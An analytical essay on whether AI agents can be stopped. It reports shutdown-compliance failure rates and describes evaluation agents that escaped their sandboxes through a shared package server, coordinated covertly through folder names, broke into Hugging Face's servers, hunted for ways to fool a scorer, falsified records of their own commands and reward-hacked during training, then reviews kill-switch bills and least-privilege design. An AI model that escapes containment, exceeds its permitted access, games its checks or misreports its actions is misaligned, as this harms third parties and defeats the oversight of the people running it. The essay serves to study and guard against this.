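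The replication on o4-mini had no failures in 100 runs with the clearer wording, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 100.

Even a low failure rate matters because companies run the same model many times. If an agent ignores one shutdown order in 1,000, about the rate for Fable 5 on SWE-bench, operators who give that order in 10,000 independent runs should expect about ten failures. The chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Most of the ten might be harmless, for instance if the agent only finishes saving a file, but operators can't choose which runs fail.

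Real failures may not be independent. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1 per cent of all requests but 18.2 per cent of those that only told it to stop. In an extreme case, an agent might obey every message except one that operators use once in every 1,000 messages. Its average failure rate would still be one in 1,000, but a company that sent that message to 10,000 running copies would stop none of them.

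## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In the shutdown tests, models that disobeyed did so inside a sandbox and harmed nobody. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had relied on the sandboxes to hold, on agents running separately to stay separate, and on its staff to notice if anything went wrong, but all three safeguards failed.

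The main accounts come from the two companies and one outside team. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. It also excluded its own detection and response from their investigation, so most of the evidence about when OpenAI noticed comes from OpenAI.

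### The way out of the sandbox

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

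OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to see the full extent of their abilities. It relied on the sandbox instead. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through a shared package server, which was connected to the internet to download packages. The isolation therefore depended on the server fetching nothing but packages.

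In general terms, the agents went through four stages.

1. On 8 July they used a flaw in the package server, previously unknown to its makers, to send requests to the internet.
2. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them with other agents.
3. On 11 July agents uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal secrets when it processed the file. About eleven hours later, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers.
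4. They used the credentials they found there to spread further. They ran commands on 41 data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the network, and copied private data and four private collections of code.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to its account as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

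OpenAI had repaired the package server only days earlier. Agents had taken control of it in late June, and on 5 and 6 July staff removed the shared password, blocked the flaw they had found and started a fresh copy of the server, which came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The repair closed the earlier route, but agents found another and had reached the internet through the fresh copy by 00:06 on 8 July.

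### How separate agents came together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and most with no permitted way to communicate. But they shared the package server, so an agent could see traces of what others had downloaded. On 8 July one agent discovered it could create folders on the server. Seven hours later, having concluded its task was impossible, it put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way.

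Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents in the evaluation never found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

The agents divided up the work and left notes for later agents. One agent with a large computing budget handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, because some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task but give the others information. In one case, an agent agreed to try something that might permanently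 crash its sandbox. When it had not reported back after ten minutes, the others warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

This behaviour is hard to attribute to a drive to survive, one explanation offered for resistance in shutdown tests. Some of the agents ended their own runs to benefit others. Many of these already expected to fail and so had little to lose, but agents with a survival instinct would probably have tried to keep running anyway. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training, where they worked in teams and benefited from helping each other.

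Because the agents cooperate through a shared message board, their escapes are also not independent. Once one agent finds a way out, all of them can use it.

### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

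The agents soon worked out how the evaluation generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of the 100 agents they examined from those that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 per cent mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, as Fortune (2026) had done in July, but on both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test. The disagreement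 is smaller than it looks, because most agents mentioned both aims and an AI did the sorting, which the investigators had no time to check closely.

The agents broke into another company's servers to evade a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the evaluation accepted any correct flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and passed. Wiener had worried about a machine that would win a war game on points while sacrificing the game's purpose, and this was a milder example. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a weakness, but the agents pursued the score.

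Early reports suggested that the agents had not realised they were doing anything wrong. Fortune wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought it "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts do not support Fortune's claim. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and their instructions limited them to using the intended weakness. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

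A few agents held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering, although it and the agent that had asked about the plan were both using a sandbox that agents had broken into. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

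These findings call for some caution. A model's written reasoning may be misleading, and the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's review of the training gives some support to Palisade's suspicion that reinforcement learning teaches models to put results ahead of instructions. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surroundings for such flaws became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model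 earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI had rewarded the behaviour without noticing, so it is fair to say that people caused it, though they neither ordered it nor foresaw where it would lead.

### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI stopped the agents after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. But they had seen parts of the problem as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

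| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what it meant |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network; responders traced this to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the package server, after their traffic had made it crash | Rebuilt the server and fixed the known flaw; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
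| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package server's accounts | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The decisive alert came more than eight days after the first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server and almost six days after the attack ended. It concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its responsibility for that attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

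The first three rows of the table are the most troubling, because each time somebody noticed that something was wrong. On 27 June the responders had the right evaluation and knew about the message board, but they let the run continue. On 5 July the security team saw another sign of the same problem and treated it as a server fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company did not yet understand what the message board implied. Like AECL after the accident in Hamilton, OpenAI fixed the immediate fault and put the system back into use.

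A person can therefore notice a fact in time without realising that it calls for intervention. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for, which is easier than what its staff faced in June.

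Hugging Face did better with less information. It had no access to the agents' reasoning and did not know who was attacking it, but its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion while it was under way. The last recorded action came about two and a half days after the first theft of secrets. Much of the damage happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The agents had been running without the kind of safety filters used in commercial AI models. Those filters blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, so they had to use an openly available one instead.

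Of two other cases from 2026, one was handled more slowly than OpenAI's and one more quickly. An agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, but this came to light only in August, at least a month later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one test, and its staff isolated the machines within an hour of detecting the actions. The Medicare delay runs from the access to its discovery, whereas the institute's hour starts at detection. The fair comparison with OpenAI is therefore the five and a half hours between its alert on 19 July and its first move to stop the evaluation, or the three weeks that had passed since its responders first looked at the agents and let them continue.

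### Stopping the agents and undoing their work

No agent is reported to have prevented staff from ending its run. The override seems to have worked when OpenAI finally gave the order, but in the hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One of them also solved its assigned challenge by attacking the software, as the evaluation intended, three minutes before staff began the shutdown.

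Finding everything that had to be stopped took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model and related models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. This fairly closely resembles the hypothetical military case in the Eurasia Review piece, in which a screen confirms a stop while a separate process continues.

Ending a run also did not remove what the agent had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Some agents had also set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs ended. An operator who thinks of shutdown as stopping one agent at a time would have missed both the stored files and the scripts.

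It is harder to say whether the agents resisted control. They undid an intervention by getting back onto the internet after staff had cut them off, but that is different from defying an order to stop. As far as their published reasoning shows, they were looking for a connection and treated the block as another technical problem. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent considered creating new ones and then wrote that it would wait. Another posted on the message board that the credentials no longer worked. This was a weak test of whether the agents would resist, because a large share of them had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, so the attack may have lost most of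 its force by accident.

The agents also tested ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained a command whose recorded result was false. All the examples the investigators found were small trials. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and seldom to hide from people, but the same methods could also deceive a person reading the record. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet the investigators found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI is referring to different attempts or different logs.

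### "Rogue" agents or a failed design

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls events like this a significant loss of control. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil and others respond that the company's design failed, and that talk of "rogue" AI shifts responsibility from the company to its product. This disagreement was relevant to the bills lawmakers proposed after the break-in, because a law must specify who has to comply with it.

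Russell is right by the UN panel's definition. For eleven days OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, and could not stop them because it did not know what they were doing. He is also right by the narrower definition in the Eurasia Review piece, because nobody at OpenAI interrupted the agents' unauthorised actions before they did serious harm.

O'Neil's side has a good deal of evidence too. OpenAI unintentionally set impossible tasks for a model it had trained not to give up. It turned off the filters, let supposedly separate agents share a server and a password, and restarted the evaluation two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI describes the break-in as a "warning shot" about dangerous actions that no human directed, which is accurate but leaves out the many human decisions and oversights that made those actions possible.

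The reduced safeguards support O'Neil most directly. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. That suggests the company had effective precautions and did not use them. However, the figure comes from OpenAI. If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still remain, and it took only one to find the credentials, although seven agents might never have found each other.

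Bad design explains only part of the break-in. The agents found several flaws that the makers of the package server had not known about, and they got out again after a competent repair. A stricter design would have made this much harder, but it would still have depended on OpenAI's engineers thinking of more routes out than the agents could. After the break-in, OpenAI advised against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

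The two readings are also more compatible than the argument over the word "rogue" suggests. A driver who takes a bend too fast loses control of the car and is responsible for losing it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but the absence of malice would not settle who is liable.

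Both sides give up part of the assumption that machines will always submit to human control. Russell's description implies that detection and intervention both failed, and it would hold even if every agent had stopped as soon as it was ordered to. O'Neil's accepts both failures and blames them on the company. It also implies that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in after what its staff had observed in May and June. But foreseeing a danger does not satisfy the assumption, which is that a machine does only what its makers instructed and could foresee, and nobody at OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The case provides the least evidence about non-resistance, and a critic of the word "rogue" can fairly say that it implies a rebellion for which there is little evidence.

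People still dispute whether known precautions, carefully applied, could prevent this from happening again. OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Many of them may have been trivial, but the more often agents from different companies do this, the less one company's mistakes can explain it. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

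## Laws that require an off switch

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require AI companies to keep a working off switch. Senator John Kennedy announced a similar bill in September. The European Union had already included a stop-button provision in its AI Act, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement that the governor vetoed. Such laws would be unnecessary if machines always submitted to human control, but they may still rest on the assumption that somebody will notice the danger in time, or that the machine will stop when told to.

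### What the four texts require

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California's SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act (House) | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | "Advanced" models sold in the US |
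| Duty | Let overseers halt the system in a safe state | Be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | Be able to stop the system, cut off users and shut it down | Have a kill switch |
| Who may order a stop | People chosen by the organisation using the system; regulators can withdraw it from the market | The developer; a court, if the attorney general sued | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |
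| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | None given in news reports |
| Status | In force, but high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In committee in late November 2026 | Blocked in September 2026 |

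Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems in use, including those that screen job applicants or score credit and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot unexpected performance and override their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

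These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for products such as lifts. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them.

SB 1047 covered large models regardless of their use. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version it controlled. The developer would also have had to state in writing when it would do this and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a way to cut off their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53,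 the AI safety law that California adopted a year later, does not require developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress, would add a government power that SB 1047 lacked. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its system after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

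- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

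The definition of loss of control doesn't require harm. An agent that removed a safety restriction to finish a job would qualify, so the secretary could act before serious damage occurred. Companies might also have to report many trivial cases.

The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the bill's drafters can't have been reacting to that disclosure. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nonetheless reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

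The date may also explain why the bill fits the break-in so badly. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, or "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. That argument might fail because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

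On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Lieu wants a vote before then. If the bill lapses, he will be well placed to try again, because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January.

Kennedy's bill has not advanced. He told the Senate that any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States should have to give it a kill switch that the company controls, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The New York Sun's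 *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary. The Associated Press canvassed Congress on 15 September and found senators in both parties who expected no AI bill to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

### What the laws take for granted

The laws don't depend much on whether makers can foresee a problem. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to deal with "unexpected performance", and the House bill's definition of loss of control begins with a goal nobody intended. But Article 14 is still limited by what makers can foresee, since it covers risks from a system's intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

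Article 14 also does the most to help people detect failures in time. It requires makers to help overseers monitor the system and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. An overseer may still miss a failure, or notice it and choose the wrong response, as the 737 MAX crews showed. The Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Because this check comes before any action, the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error in time.

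The House bill counts it as an incident when a system hides from a monitoring mechanism, but doesn't require companies to have such a mechanism. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so they don't have to report one they never notice. OpenAI's decisive alert came almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so even a perfect off switch and an immediate report at that point would not have prevented the attack.

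All four texts require an effective means of intervention, but they differ in how they treat a model that resists it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that people have already caught models trying all three. Under SB 1047, a model that kept running for any reason, including its own resistance, would not have counted as fully shut down, and the company would have failed to meet its duty. The House bill treats interference with a shutdown order as an incident, but only outside testing. A company would therefore not have to report that its model had sabotaged shutdown in the company's own experiments, as several models did in Palisade's.

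A reasonable argument for that exception is that companies might test less if they had to send every bad result to the government. However, the exception also means the government might not learn that a model resists shutdown until it does so in real use.

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban building superintelligence and systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to a summary from Sanders's office. A ban on an ability would be hard to apply. Read literally, it would cover several models on sale in 2025 that could interfere with a shutdown in a maths test, even though they rarely or never did so once their instructions were clear.

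### Copies and open models

A company can stop a model that runs only on its own servers by refusing to run it. This is more powerful than stopping agents one at a time, because every agent that depends on the model stops too, including any the company doesn't know about. But the company has to find every copy first. OpenAI found a version of its research model still running six days after reporting that it had shut everything down.

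A company cannot shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model. Once it publishes the weights, the numerical settings produced by training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. SB 1047 therefore limited its full shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. In a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu accepted that his bill as written doesn't cover open-weight models. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar connection. A cloud company that hosted an open model and earned enough from it might still have to be able to shut down its own copy.

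The same problem arises if a model gains access to its own weights and copies itself elsewhere. The House bill counts unauthorised access to the weights as loss of control, but the secretary can give orders only to the company, which may not be able to reach the copy.

The four texts require particular companies to be able to stop particular systems. None of them requires a universal switch, which Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, thinks is almost impossible. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, he compares it to shutting down the internet globally, which is a fair comparison for AI as a whole.

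Article 14 avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to the finished product. If a company builds an open-weight model into a system for screening job applicants, it has to provide a way to halt that system, no matter who trained the model. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to high-risk systems. This gives the switch to the people running the model, which won't help if they are criminals who ignore the law.

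### Services that depend on the system

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill would not cover most such software, because few of the companies selling it earn $500 million a year from an advanced model. But a hospital's prescription software might stop working if it relied on a covered model and somebody shut that model down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises this concern about continuity for businesses.

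Suppose 5,000 organisations use the same model, and an agent at one of them starts attacking other companies' computers. Suspending that organisation's account stops the agent without affecting the other 4,999 customers. But if the cause is a flaw in the model, the other customers' agents may do the same, and a complete shutdown may be safer. The right choice depends on information that people are unlikely to have in the first hour.

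The House bill allows for this better than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Its rules could include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the same flaw, which may be hard to establish if the flaw came from training. The secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, as SB 1047 required developers to do during a shutdown. The House bill requires the company to warn users of a shutdown order only "to the extent practicable", so a hospital might not learn of the order until its software stops working.

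Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a system can be brought to a halt in a safe state, which is more demanding than requiring only that it can be stopped. A developer can stop a model without knowing what its customers use it for, but it can't know whether they will be safe afterwards. If a hospital uses the model, for example, someone who understands the hospital has to plan for the shutdown.

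### Who presses the button

Ordinary businesses already face this question. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide when AI built into a company's software has to stop. The four texts give different answers, and each answer has a weakness. Under Article 14, the overseer is close to the system but may know nothing about similar failures elsewhere. The developer can see more of those failures but loses money by shutting down its own product. Governments don't have that conflict of interest, but they usually know less and act more slowly.

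The break-in is evidence against relying on companies alone. OpenAI's staff had reason to stop the evaluation on 27 June but let it continue. A law requiring OpenAI to be able to stop the evaluation would have made no difference, because it already could.

It isn't clear that a government would have done better. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately to deal with cyber intrusions. The procedure in the House bill supports his view. Officials must learn of the incident, probably from the company, then consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The agents spent less than three days attacking Hugging Face. The power would be more useful against a danger that lasted for weeks, or against a company that knew about a danger and refused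 to act.

Thierer also thinks officials are more likely to use the power wrongly. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but it might have been offline for a week by the time the secretary's decision was due. Letting companies delay an order until a judge had ruled would protect them better, but it would make the power nearly useless in an emergency.

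Another bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could use this power before an incident, so its use would depend even more on official judgement.

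### Evidence that the switch works

A company may believe it can shut down a system and be wrong, perhaps because it has forgotten a server or because another program restarts the model. The EU AI Act requires makers to have high-risk products assessed against its requirements, including those of Article 14, before the products go on sale. For most of the listed uses, makers do the assessment themselves. SB 1047's annual audit would have provided an outside check, though reading a shutdown plan tells an auditor less than watching a shutdown.

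The House bill requires the government to verify a shutdown through an audit, inspection or other review, but only after the secretary has ordered the shutdown and the company has confirmed that it is complete. The first required test of the switch could therefore come during a real emergency. The secretary could investigate earlier, and the rules might call for drills, but the bill doesn't require either. It does require the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

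The bill also makes an exception for violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults and repair them. But it could also excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, because the exception isn't limited to defects found in ordinary checks.

The fines would hurt smaller companies much more than large ones. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would make about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $2 million a day would exceed its earnings. If it earned $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, even the $20 million fine for defying an order would take less than a fifth of a day's earnings. A very large company might therefore lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which may matter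 more to such a company than the fine.

### The case for a legal duty

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that the bill is needed because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their models. An obvious objection is that a developer running a model on its own servers already has the basic ability to shut it down. OpenAI used that ability in July.

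The stronger argument for a duty is that companies could lose the ability to shut down their systems without deciding to give it up. A developer might install copies on customers' own computers, promise uninterrupted service, or let so many systems depend on one model that nobody dared to turn it off. Each decision could make commercial sense. Keeping a backup ready and practising shutdowns takes money and staff, and a company that does neither may save money for years before anything goes wrong. The Therac-25's makers left out hardware protection that their earlier machine had, when many companies thought such protection wasn't worth the expense. A legal duty would make competitors bear the same cost, so a careful company would not be at a disadvantage.

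Thierer worries that companies would meet the standard and then stop, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". That could happen, particularly if companies only had to provide written evidence. But a minimum reduces safety only if companies would have done more without it, and the argument for the duty is strongest where they would have done less. His objection supports making companies demonstrate a shutdown more than it supports having no requirement.

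### Off switches and unnecessary access

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to direct work on machine learning ethics at X, thinks the bills focus on the wrong problem. Zee News quotes her as saying that talk of "a big off switch" lets the industry avoid the deeper problem of companies giving agents more tools and credentials than their work requires. She also wants companies to have effective shutdown capabilities, but objects to treating them as the main remedy.

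Her argument is persuasive because limits on access work before anyone has noticed a problem. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack another company's servers, even if everyone responsible is asleep. The break-in supports her argument about tools, since OpenAI's agents escaped through an internet-connected server they all shared. It is weaker evidence for limiting credentials, because nobody gave the agents the Hugging Face credentials, which they found exposed online and on Hugging Face's own servers.

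Chowdhury adds that systems trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle, which she calls "a design and training problem". A law that requires a switch doesn't fix the training, but a switch that cuts off the model's computing power will still work on a badly trained model if the model can't reach it.

Access limits also depend on foreseeing risks, because somebody has to decide in advance which tools are safe to provide. An agent that manages a company's payments needs access to its bank account, so removing unnecessary permissions won't remove that danger. An off switch is useful for the remaining risks, provided somebody is monitoring the agent.

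Legislators could require both. In September Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, identifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Based on WLRN's description, the act seems to address detection more directly than either kill-switch bill, and it comes closer to Chowdhury's concern about what agents can reach.

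## Engineering for AI that may not obey

Chowdhury's advice to limit what agents can reach is an old rule in computer security called least privilege. Engineers give a program only the access its job requires. They can take the same approach to the rest of the design, so that an agent that ignores an instruction can do little harm.

Suppose a bus company uses an AI agent to order spare parts. Each day the agent reads the maintenance records and the stock list, works out what the workshop will need and sends about 100 orders to suppliers. It isn't obviously dangerous, but it spends the company's money, and buses stay in the depot if the brake pads don't arrive.

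The agent's model acts through a surrounding program, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a harness. The harness determines what the agent can do, so a model's agreement to stop provides little protection if the harness still lets it use its tools. The company should therefore put its limits in the harness and in the purchasing system behind it, as well as in the agent's instructions.

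### Permissions, approvals and spending limits

Letting the agent use the purchasing manager's account would be the quickest way to set it up, but the agent could then do everything the manager can, including adding suppliers and changing their bank details, and the records would not distinguish its actions from his. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew giving an agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions for its particular task. The parts agent needs to read the maintenance records and the stock list and submit orders to approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to edit the records, create accounts or browse the web.

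Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the parts agent's credential lasts an hour, another program has to keep renewing it, and the agent loses access within an hour of the last renewal. A copy of the credential left in a file also stops working within an hour.

Permissions tend to accumulate because people quickly notice a missing one but rarely an unneeded one. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests picking a random account used by a program and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. A company that needs two days to find this out for its parts agent can't claim to have kept the agent's permissions minimal. The answer should also cover the systems that rely on the agent's work. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, warns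 that agents' autonomy and access can cause failures to spread across connected systems. For example, if the agent could edit the stock list, a false entry might lead the scheduling software to take buses out of service.

A supplier will usually take back a box of filters, but not a windscreen cut to size. When an order is hard to undo, the agent should only prepare it, and a separate service should send it after a person has approved the supplier, quantity and price. The agent never holds the credential needed to send the order, so it can't skip the approval.

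Asking for too many approvals makes each one less useful. The Therac-25's operators, for example, learned to press "P". If ten of the 100 daily orders are irreversible and each takes three minutes to check, the manager can check just those ten in half an hour a day. Checking all 100 would take five hours, and he would probably soon stop reading them.

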